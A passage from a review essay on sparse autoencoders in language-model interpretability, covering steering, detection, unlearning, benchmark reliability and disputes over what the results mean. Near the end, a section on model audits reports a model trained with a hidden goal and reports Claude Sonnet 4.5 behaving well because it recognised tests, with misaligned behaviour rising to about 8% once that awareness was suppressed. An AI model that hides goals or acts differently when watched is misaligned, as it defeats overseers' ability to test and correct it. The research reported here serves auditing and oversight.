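Steering means changing a model's activations so that a chosen concept appears in its answers, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways to do this on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four places in the models. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

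$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/u + 1/v}$$

Here *c*, *u* and *v* are the three sets of points. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't address the question therefore scores zero.

The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detected concepts in text. One baseline, difference in means, computes a concept's direction by subtracting the average activations on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it.

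| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, or asking the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE entry chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs did much worse than prompting at steering, but better than the linear probe, which had beaten them at detection. A direction that is good for recognising a concept is not necessarily good for producing it, so a ranking on one task may not carry over to another.

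Much of the failure at detection came from the descriptions, which a language model had written and which often described particular words instead of broader ideas. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples instead to choose dictionary entries, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 without retraining the SAEs. The dictionaries had contained more than the first test measured, as one would expect from a benchmark mismatch. However, the change did not improve steering.

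In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) extended the same idea using posts from online question-and-answer forums, where users had tagged their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for Gemma Scope entries that were active on posts with a given tag. With these labels, SAE steering came close to Wu and colleagues' score for fine-tuning but still scored below prompting.

Again the gain needed no new dictionaries, which supports the explanation that the benchmark was mismatched. But the comparison favours the SAEs in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best pairs of entries and tags for each forum, while Wu and colleagues had tested concepts drawn at random from a long list. Jørgensen and Hansen also reused the fine-tuning score from the earlier study instead of measuring it on the new concepts. Prompting improved on the simpler forum tags, so fine-tuning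 might have improved too. The experiment shows that some SAE entries steer well, but not that a user with a particular concept in mind will find one that does. It also leaves open whether better training would produce more entries that steer well.

### Removing knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. Changing a single biology-related feature could make a model fail some of the test questions with little effect on other subjects. They had to make the feature's strength negative, because setting it to zero did not work. Changing several features at once removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning technique.

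Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve. This is consistent with a field held back by a missing tool, but the experiment could not show whether either improvement was possible. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success with a different intervention, which fixes a dictionary entry's strength only under certain conditions. If that result holds up, part of the earlier failure came from how the researchers used the dictionary rather than from the dictionary itself.

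The tests on harmful requests, the 113 tasks, steering and removing knowledge correspond to the four failures in the probability model, and they are not independent either. The first three relied mainly on Gemma Scope, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results with SAEs for another model, Llama 3.1. Some researchers worked on more than one of the studies. If Gemma Scope has a flaw that other SAEs don't share, several of the failures provide little more evidence than one would, as with the perceptron groups of the 1960s.

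### Models with random weights

The early successes also needed checking. Researchers had often judged SAEs by asking a language model to describe an entry based on texts that activated it, then testing whether the description predicted which other texts would activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, after erasing what the models had learned by replacing their trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

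In many cases, SAEs trained on the random models scored about as well as those trained on the real ones, especially for the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself has a sparse structure, which even a random network passes on. The word "average", for example, starts with the same activations every time it appears, so an SAE can easily give it an entry with a simple description. When they gave each occurrence of a word new random activations, the scores fell almost to chance.

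The trained models did differ from the random ones in entropy, which measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. An entry active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as it should if the entries there stand for more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the random models. The SAEs had therefore found something that the trained models had learned, but the usual score did not measure it.

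This is the reverse of a benchmark mismatch, because a test may have shown progress that had not happened. That would make the later disappointment look like a steeper fall than it was. The study doesn't measure whether more work on SAEs would bring further gains, so it is not evidence for or against either saturation or a missing tool.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language models and randomised the SAEs instead. In one baseline, every dictionary entry kept its random starting direction while the rest of the SAE learned as usual. In another, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A third baseline fixed the encoder, which decides when each entry is active.

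| Score | Baselines with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small differences suggest that these scores are weak evidence for a meaningful dictionary. But the second baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to the start. In this experiment's 2,304-dimensional space, nearly all pairs of directions are almost at right angles, so each entry could move a long way towards a real concept and still count as nearly random. The baselines with completely fixed parts don't have this problem.

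Like the study of random models, this experiment is evidence about how much the earlier scores meant. It can't show whether a dictionary has nothing left to improve or needs a better training method, and it doesn't address attention or hype.

### Returns to more training data

A more direct test of saturation is to increase the effort and measure the gain. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models, using activations from 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens and keeping the other training settings the same.

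Reconstruction with 25 million training tokens was generally very close to the result with 500 million, and even 5 million left only a modest gap. Scores for detecting a known concept from a single entry also changed little overall. The accuracy of descriptions sometimes fell with more data, and success at removing knowledge depended heavily on the SAE's design. In one SAE with 16,000 entries, going from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the single-entry detection score from 0.756 to 0.805 but lowered the score for changing one attribute without disturbing others from 0.657 to 0.641.

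The entries kept changing long after reconstruction had levelled off. Ghosh and colleagues looked for the most similar entry in the 500-million-token SAE to each entry, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They called the result a counterpart if both methods chose the same entry, and a strict match if both similarities were also above 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, one of the language models.

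| Training tokens | Counterparts, ReLU | Strict matches, ReLU | Counterparts, BatchTopK | Strict matches, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

ReLU here is the original design with a sparsity penalty. Whether the strict matches show diminishing returns depends on whether we measure the gain per million tokens or per doubling of tokens. For BatchTopK, the gain per million tokens fell from about 0.7 percentage points between 5 and 25 million tokens to about 0.5 between 25 and 50 million. But the first step covered more than two doublings, so the gain per doubling rose from about 6 points to 12.

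The strict matches also don't show that independent runs find the same entries. All the comparisons were with one run, and in two of the three matched pairs that the researchers printed, the entries had the same number in both dictionaries. With thousands of entries, that would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random directions. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier work found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different entries. Later work found that the unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction, and that groups of them cover much the same directions from run to run.

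The study is good evidence that reconstruction is close to saturated with respect to data, but it suggests that the recurrence of entries is not. However, it measures returns to data, not to researchers' work, and compares only existing designs, so it can't rule out that a new method would start another rise.

### A ceiling that moves

A dictionary can also grow. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on Llama 3.1, varying the size of the dictionary, the length of training and the number of different activations. They found that a few activations could go a long way. For the smallest dictionary, repeating the same 20 million activations 64 times worked almost as well as using 1.28 billion new ones. Larger dictionaries needed more variety, but explained more of the variation:

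| Dictionary entries | Best explained variance | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 0.028 |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 0.022 |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 0.017 |

Each doubling added less than the one before. The researchers' fitted curve levels off at 0.760, so by that estimate a larger dictionary could add at most another 0.04. They ran each configuration once, gave no error bars, and estimated the ceiling by extending the curve beyond their data.

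The estimated ceiling also depends on how many entries may be active at once. The 96 SAEs used an average of 32 per token. A JumpReLU SAE with only 32,000 entries, but about 100 active at a time, reached 0.763 and so passed the estimated limit. A formula by Gao and colleagues, which *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes, shows why this can happen:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here *L* is the reconstruction error, *n* is the number of dictionary entries and *k* is the number active at once. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate set by *α(k)*. *B(k)* is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets, and it changes with *k*. A team that kept *k* fixed could therefore mistake the error floor at that setting for a limit of the whole approach.

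Allowing more active entries can make rarely active ones less consistent when a text is reworded. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the older model GPT-2 and reworded each text without changing its meaning. As *k*, the number of entries allowed to be active, rose from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rarely active entry stayed active after rewording fell from 0.645 to 0.497. These entries often only just made it into the top *k*, so a small change in wording could push them out. Dictionary size made little difference.

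Better reconstruction can therefore make a dictionary less dependable, and a funder who followed only the reconstruction score would miss this. Huang and colleagues partly fixed the flaw by training the SAEs to keep active entries ranked above their closest competitors after rewording. The chance rose by almost 9 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. We would expect a targeted repair like this to work if added effort still brought gains, as in a hype correction. But the result concerns one property in a few models, and doesn't show that SAEs will beat baselines on practical tasks.

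### Data with known answers

Researchers can check SAEs against a known list of concepts by making artificial activations from concepts they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues made 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. They gave each SAE the correct number of entries and of active entries per example, which nobody could do for a real model.

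When all the concepts were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, yet these three designs still explained about 67% of the variation. The researchers then made some concepts much rarer than others, as in real text, so that the most common appeared about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common concepts. All four explained about 71% of the variation, so their reconstruction scores were about the same even though TopK had recovered up to six times as many concepts as the others.

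Saturation, in the sense of having nothing left to find, can't explain these failures, because the researchers had put the concepts in the data themselves. One design's success on the easier data also shows that a small change in the training method can make a very large difference. Both results support the explanation that the field is missing a tool, at least for artificial data.

An SAE has to learn both a dictionary and a quick way to work out which entries are active. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the quick encoder with a slower procedure called FISTA. For each example, FISTA starts with every entry's strength at zero, then repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the error and sets small ones back to zero. The paper tested the methods on combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training.

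With the true dictionary, classifiers using FISTA were about 97% accurate on the new combinations, for anything from 50 to 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary that an SAE had learned, FISTA did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the dictionary's entries pointed in the wrong directions. More training data did not close the gap. An older way to learn dictionaries, which alternates between FISTA and small corrections to the entries, worked well for up to about 500 concepts, where it reached 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it fell behind the probe.

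Theory gives another reason to think a better method could exist. Suppose a model represents a million concepts, with 100 active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 100 × ln(1,000,000/100) ≈ 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

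The situation is similar to that of neural networks in 1961, when researchers knew of weights that worked but had no general way to learn them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could supply a dictionary that worked but had no way to learn one for many thousands of concepts. This describes the missing tool much more precisely than a general hope for better SAEs, and other researchers can test a proposed solution on the same artificial data.

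The comparison fails if real models don't store concepts the way the artificial data assumes. On eight text-classification tasks with a real Gemma 2 model, the older dictionary method averaged 95.8% accuracy, slightly ahead of a linear probe at 95.6%. It beat a TopK SAE, which averaged 94.6%, on all eight tasks. But these tasks used familiar kinds of text. The artificial data showed the largest advantage on withheld combinations of concepts, and no public test yet withholds known combinations in natural language.

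## Disputes over what the sparse autoencoder results mean

People who know these experiments well have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAEs in March 2025, but other groups kept designing new dictionaries and finding new uses for existing ones. The two sides mostly accept each other's results but disagree about what caused the failures.

### DeepMind's change of course

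Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discussed the decision publicly with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Besides the poor result on harmful requests, Nanda pointed to other failed attempts at practical tasks and to faults in the SAEs, such as missing concepts and entries that stay inactive on texts that should activate them. Most of the few successes seemed contrived to him or came from open-ended exploration. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses should not be so hard to find.

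The strength of this argument depends on how useful we expected SAEs to be. If a method beat its baseline on half of the tasks people care about, four independent attempts would all fail only 6% of the time. If it beat its baseline on one task in ten, they would all fail 66% of the time. A run of failures is therefore strong evidence that SAEs are not a general-purpose tool, but only weak evidence that they are not useful for specialised tasks. Smith and colleagues similarly no longer expected SAEs to transform the field, but still expected them to help in some situations, especially in investigating puzzling behaviour.

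They also saw more than one possible explanation for the result on harmful requests. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the benchmark was mismatched, because it tested for something that no dictionary would contain. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it, which better training might fix. Since they could not tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, they did not declare the approach exhausted. They said they might return to it if somebody made significant progress on its main problems, and they advised other researchers to study why SAEs fail instead of pursuing slightly better reconstruction.

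By December 2025 the team had also given up its larger aim of almost completely reverse-engineering models. Its members regretted spending much of 2024 on reducing reconstruction error, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. They still thought SAEs were a powerful way to explore a model without a question in mind, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. A funder could accept this judgement about returns per unit of effort without believing that the field is saturated.

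### The longer record of interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes a much broader case for saturation. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and a co-author argue that more than a decade of attempts to explain models part by part has produced repeated excitement and almost no lasting results. They give several examples from before SAEs:

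- In 2015 researchers began making pictures that strongly activated a single unit in an image classifier. Some units seemed to detect whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps from one such method hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers.
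- In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one unit of the language model BERT. The pattern disappeared when they used another dataset.
- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the units behind one task in a model with 70 billion weights. Those units explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

The saliency result closely resembles the later finding that SAEs trained on random models score about as well as those trained on real ones. The similarity supports the claim that the field has repeatedly trusted methods before checking them properly.

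It is less clear whether the record predicts the future of SAEs. These methods share a goal but use different techniques, and one technique can be exhausted without the next being exhausted too. They may also share a faulty assumption, that single units or directions correspond to concepts people would recognise. If so, the list contains fewer independent failures than it seems to, as with the perceptron groups, and a method without that assumption might do better.

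Hendrycks also argues that a large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind fits in a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. This is a good argument against complete explanations, but it doesn't rule out useful partial ones. A paragraph couldn't describe a whole hospital, but it may be enough to explain why one patient received the wrong dose.

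The article recommends studying patterns across many units, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It resembles linear probes and difference in means, the simple methods that beat SAEs at detecting known concepts. Those results are better evidence for representation engineering than for his claim that the older approach has little left to find.

### Marks and Nanda on the harmful-request test

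Marks thought the DeepMind team could not learn what it wanted to know from this test. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he argued, a classifier that used only a few of those concepts might not perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe.

Suppose that recognising a harmful request takes small clues from 200 concepts. A perfect dictionary would contain all 200, but a classifier limited to five entries would miss most of the clues, while a probe could use them all. In Marks's view, the experiment had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He considered this a reasonable question with a useful negative answer, but it was about interpretability in general, and a failure would not show that the dictionary was bad.

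Nanda replied that people do want to detect harmful requests, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't, whatever the reason. He would have been satisfied with a score slightly below the probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The published results only partly support this, because the best classifier based on a single entry came close to the probe.

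Marks also distinguished two lessons that people can draw when a simple method matches an SAE. The first is that the SAE's earlier success was less impressive than it looked, and the second is that interpretability of any kind is needed less often than people thought. He counts a probe as an ordinary classifier if nobody looks at what it has learned, so a probe that beats an SAE is mostly evidence for the second lesson. His defence of SAEs therefore weakens the case for interpretability research as a whole.

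Marks thought it would be fairer to let people read the entries and remove irrelevant ones. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. They could make the classifier ignore gender by switching off the entries related to it, without any examples labelled to separate gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he had thought, though he still expected the method to help where no such shortcut exists.

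Some of the disagreement concerns problems that have not arisen yet, so tests of today's SAEs cannot settle it. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He saw more value in cases where no data can isolate the behaviour being studied. For example, a model that says what it believes is correct and a model that says what it thinks the user believes is correct will give the same answers as long as the user is right. Another participant doubted that developers would face this problem if they worked as hard on collecting data as on interpretability.

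### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific version of the benchmark-mismatch explanation, separating acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Detection, steering and knowledge removal all start with a chosen concept. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question, such as why some headlines get more clicks, and wants a list of concepts as the answer.

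They explain the failures on known concepts by noting that an SAE computes its features from the original activations, so it can't hold more information about a text than those activations do. With enough labelled examples, a probe on the activations should therefore do at least as well as one on the SAE's features. This doesn't fully explain the results, because SAEs also failed to help when labels were scarce, where many researchers had hoped a well-organised dictionary would be useful.

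An unreliable entry also does less harm in discovery. Suppose 1,000 headlines in a collection are about protests and one entry responds to 600 of them. As a detector, it misses 400. But a researcher who reads its description and suspects that protests attract clicks can have people or a language model label every headline, then test the idea on all 1,000 without the SAE.

Rajiv Movva, one of the authors of the position paper, and other colleagues had tested discovery in this way:

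1. They turned each text into a list of numbers with a language model and trained an SAE on the lists.
2. They selected the entries that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks on a headline.
3. A language model described the texts that activated each selected entry.
4. They tested each description as a hypothesis about the outcome.

The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as prompting a language model directly or using older ways of sorting texts by topic. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The researchers named a better test and the method beat several baselines on it, which is the kind of evidence a claim of benchmark mismatch needs. But some of the same people made the method, the test and the argument. Language models have also improved a lot since then, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with a current one.

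The distinction also has a counterexample. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to match SAEs at finding an unexpected flaw in a dataset, which is a case of discovering an unknown concept. Peng and colleagues allow for exceptions in the other direction, citing increasingly good SAE results on known concepts, especially when cost matters. Their distinction describes where SAEs have done relatively well so far, and it predicts that SAEs should beat strong baselines in future discovery tests. Even if they do, a critic could still say that the most important safety problems involve known concepts.

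### Benchmarks that miss improvements

Researchers choose between SAE designs largely with a set of tests called SAEBench. If those tests are unreliable, researchers may discard real improvements and build on changes that don't help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random choices made during testing. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single comparison to be reliable.

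| What the test measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting known concepts with five entries, on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading association by switching off 500 entries | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Harming one classifier but not related ones by switching off 50 entries | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last test, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before anyone could trust the difference. Scores typically vary by 0.021 between runs. If a researcher tried ten changes that had no real effect and kept the one with the best score, that score would be about 0.032, or a third, above the true average through luck alone.

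Chanin also saved SAEs at different points in their training, and the better-trained ones scored lower on both tests that involve switching off entries when he switched off 500. He then compared four versions of one design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs.

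This supports the idea that progress between similar SAEs could have gone unnoticed, but it doesn't explain why SAEs did worse than ordinary methods. The most reliable measure Chanin tested uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, and SAEs had shown no overall advantage on those.

Researchers have also assumed that a more interpretable SAE will be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this by training 90 SAEs on three language models. The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered the model's output was 0.298, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

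They then selected entries by how much each one changed the model's predictions of the next word. This improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, without any retraining, but the relationship with interpretability disappeared. Much of the earlier weakness in steering had therefore come from choosing the wrong entries. But the 53% gain is over another way of using SAEs, so it doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with prompting.

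Other measurement errors make SAEs look better than they are. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 entries. The ten most frequently active entries typically supplied 7.8% of the total activity on a text, and over 30% in some SAEs. The entries that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate others. The usual average counts every entry equally, so thousands of clear but rarely used entries can hide a few confusing ones that matter much more. A better benchmark could therefore reveal both progress and faults that current measurements miss.

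### How two studies of classification can disagree

An October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues compared papers that reached opposite conclusions about the same use of SAEs. One disagreement is about text classification. Kantamneni and colleagues reported negative results, but Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE classifiers did better than ordinary ones on models from the same family.

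A model produces a separate list of activations for every token, but a classifier usually needs one list for the whole text. The simplest method is to use the last token's list. Another is to take the highest value each dictionary entry reaches anywhere in the text. If a question names a dangerous chemical in its fourth word, the second method keeps the high value for that chemical's entry, while the last token's list may have lost some of the information.

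Gallifant and colleagues compared their SAE classifiers with a baseline that saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried combining SAE entries across the text, which made the SAEs look better. They then gave the ordinary classifier a similar advantage by letting it learn how much weight to give each token, and much of the SAEs' apparent lead disappeared. The two papers are compatible, since SAE classifiers can beat a weak baseline and still have little advantage over a strong one.

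This explanation is incomplete because the papers also differed in their data, classifiers and ways of choosing entries. The survey recommends keeping the model, data, number of labels and tuning time constant, then changing one thing at a time. Only the comparison within Kantamneni and colleagues' study shows directly that the choice of baseline affected the results.

The wording of a prompt can inflate a reported gain, just as a weak baseline can. In one study in the survey, researchers strengthened entries related to sentiment to help a model classify film reviews. The score rose from 45 to 82 out of 100 with one prompt, but only from 86 to 89 with another. A paper that used only the first prompt would have reported a gain about twelve times as large as a paper that used only the second.

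The survey also compares ways to make a model answer in a chosen language. The difference-in-means method scored 84.5 out of 100 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE entries, while asking the model to use the language scored about 67. SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, so the test compared two complete procedures and doesn't show that the SAE dictionary alone caused the gap. The result still gives a user who wants to control the language little reason to choose an SAE.

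### What new tools have improved

Supporters have suggested several missing tools, and some of them now exist in an early form.

The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, blogging as agarriga, blames some of the bad results on poor automatic descriptions of dictionary entries. Language models write these descriptions, so he expects them to improve as the models do. The descriptions can clearly be improved, since the same dictionaries detected concepts far better when researchers chose entries using labelled examples. But people who have labelled examples can train a probe, so better descriptions matter most where there are no labels, and they would not help with concepts that the dictionary lacks.

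Nested dictionaries address a different fault, called absorption. An entry for animals may stay inactive on the word "rabbit" because the entry for rabbits already includes the fact that they are animals. Using the animal entry as a detector would then miss rabbits. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another. The smallest has to rebuild the activations by itself, so it tends to keep general concepts, and the larger ones add detail. Smith and colleagues called it an optimistic sign that such a small change had greatly reduced absorption. Even so, the design recovered almost none of the concepts in the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used.

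Other designs need information that nobody has about a real model. In one artificial test described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a method built on assumed concept frequencies recovered all the concepts when the assumptions were right, but only 3.9% when they were wrong.

A third group of tools does not assume that every concept lies along a straight line. Temperatures from freezing to hot, for example, may lie along a curve. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that an ordinary SAE breaks such a curve into overlapping pieces, with one entry for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Goodfire's researchers grouped entries by how their activity was related, and recovered whole curves and surfaces from Llama 3.1 without telling the program what to look for. The dictionaries therefore contained structure that people had missed by reading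 one entry at a time.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE encoder can find only concepts with certain shapes, and introduces an SAE called SpaDE for concepts that differ in complexity and that no flat boundary can separate. SpaDE found concepts that other SAEs missed. Neither this result nor Goodfire's shows that the recovered shapes help with a practical task, but both are what we would expect if part of the problem was a wrong theory of how models store concepts.

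Circuit tracing goes further by connecting entries in different parts of a model to show how it reaches an answer. It often uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn how one layer's activity produces a later layer's activity. Peng and colleagues describe an Anthropic study in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Entries for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" became active before the model began the second line, so it had apparently planned the rhyme. When the model added 36 and 59, one entry represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50 while another tracked the last digit, and together they gave 95.

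The researchers checked the rhyme by changing the entries and observing the effect on the poem. Such checks are valuable but can mislead, as an example from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has three activations and its output is the sum of the last two. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. A researcher copies A's activity along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B:

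$$(0,0,0) \;\longrightarrow\; (1,1,0), \qquad \text{output} = 1 + 0 = 1$$

B now gives the same output as A, but by a route that the model does not normally use. A's output came from the third activation, which the researcher never changed. The researcher may wrongly conclude that this direction explains the difference.

Circuit researchers can at least work with imperfect dictionaries by adding the reconstruction error to the circuit as a separate part, as agarriga explains. If removing the error hardly changes the model's answer, the dictionary has probably captured what matters for that question. A large change shows that the explanation is incomplete. This test makes some individual explanations more trustworthy, even though reconstruction in general has not improved.

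### Whether enthusiasm fell too far

Garriga-Alonso bases his charge of overcorrection partly on what SAEs can already do. Many SAE entries make no sense, but a good share do, and some reliably detect simple concepts. He also thinks that the comparison with random models exposed a weakness in automatic descriptions more than in SAEs. He admits that SAEs did not help in his own research, which makes his optimism more credible, but that optimism is still a prediction about what better engineering could achieve.

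His history of the boom gives some support to the view that this was a hype correction. He attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring, and he dates the turn in opinion to the DeepMind post. A boom that depended partly on one person's enthusiasm could have ended because one team was disappointed, even with relatively little new evidence.

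Publication counts don't show a fall. Of the 138 studies in the survey, 1 is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 are from 2025 and 66 are from 2026, through mid-October. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure growth, because they selected the studies for relevance and counted a 2024 draft published in 2025 under the later year. Research also takes time to appear, so some of the 2026 papers probably began before the DeepMind post. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a collapse in activity.

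It is harder to tell whether results have kept coming at their usual rate. The new methods for selecting entries for steering and for reducing absorption show that targeted work can still bring gains. But we have no reliable record of the earlier rate, partly because the field measured its progress with the tests that Chanin found inadequate. The failures against simple baselines also show that the field's problems go beyond a fall in hype.

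### SAEs in model audits

Audits are a natural use for SAEs, because an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped reveal the goal, but so did searching the training data by meaning. Marks concluded that simple methods could explain more about a model than he had thought. The search worked partly because the data included some obviously suspicious documents, which an auditor can't always expect to have.

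Anthropic faced a real problem of this kind before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% in existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. When researchers weakened its awareness of being tested by subtracting the matching direction from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering with SAE entries worked no better than this simpler method. The researchers already knew which concept they wanted to change, so the result fits the distinction between known and unknown concepts.

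Researchers can also use an SAE to examine the data used to train a model. Peng and colleagues describe a study of human ratings that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. The study found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability. A developer might not have thought to check for either pattern. To show that an SAE is worth using here, auditors would have to compare it with a current language model given the same ratings.

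### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A contest to find hidden flaws would test benchmark mismatch most directly. An independent group could train 80 models, each with one unusual behaviour, and give half to teams with existing SAEs and half to teams without them. All teams would have the same time, computing power and access to current language models. If the teams with SAEs found 80% of the flaws and the teams without them found 50%, the difference would be about three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Some trials should withhold the training data, so that searching it can't solve every case.

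Another experiment would test whether better ways to learn dictionaries matter. Researchers could label several concepts in ordinary text and leave certain combinations of them out of the training examples, such as legal language in poems. They would then compare existing SAEs, slower dictionary methods and probes on those combinations. On artificial data, the slower methods did better with a few hundred concepts but lost that advantage with many more, so the test should gradually increase the number of concepts.

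Funders could also pay for a year of targeted repairs. Before starting, each team would write down the fault it planned to fix and the improvement it expected on a practical task. An outside group would measure the results across several training runs of each SAE.

| Explanation | Contest with existing SAEs | New combinations in ordinary text | A year of targeted repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | No advantage | No dictionary method beats the probe | Few practical gains, even when a fault is fixed |
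| Hype correction | Modest advantage on some flaws | Existing SAEs improve gradually | Steady gains at about the predicted rate |
| Missing tool | Little advantage | A new way to learn dictionaries beats both existing SAEs and the probe | Little gain until the tool arrives, then a jump |
| Benchmark mismatch | Clear advantage | No particular change | Gains in discovery that detection tests don't register |

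The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues suggests a further precaution, testing every dictionary with the same methods of selecting and using entries. Otherwise, a team could win because it selected its entries well, and a funder might pay for new dictionaries when better selection would have been enough.

The contest would be the best experiment to run first, because it can use existing SAEs and its result would bear on the use that critics and supporters both consider most promising. If SAEs did well, that would point strongly to benchmark mismatch, but if they did badly, the other two experiments would be needed to tell saturation from a missing tool.
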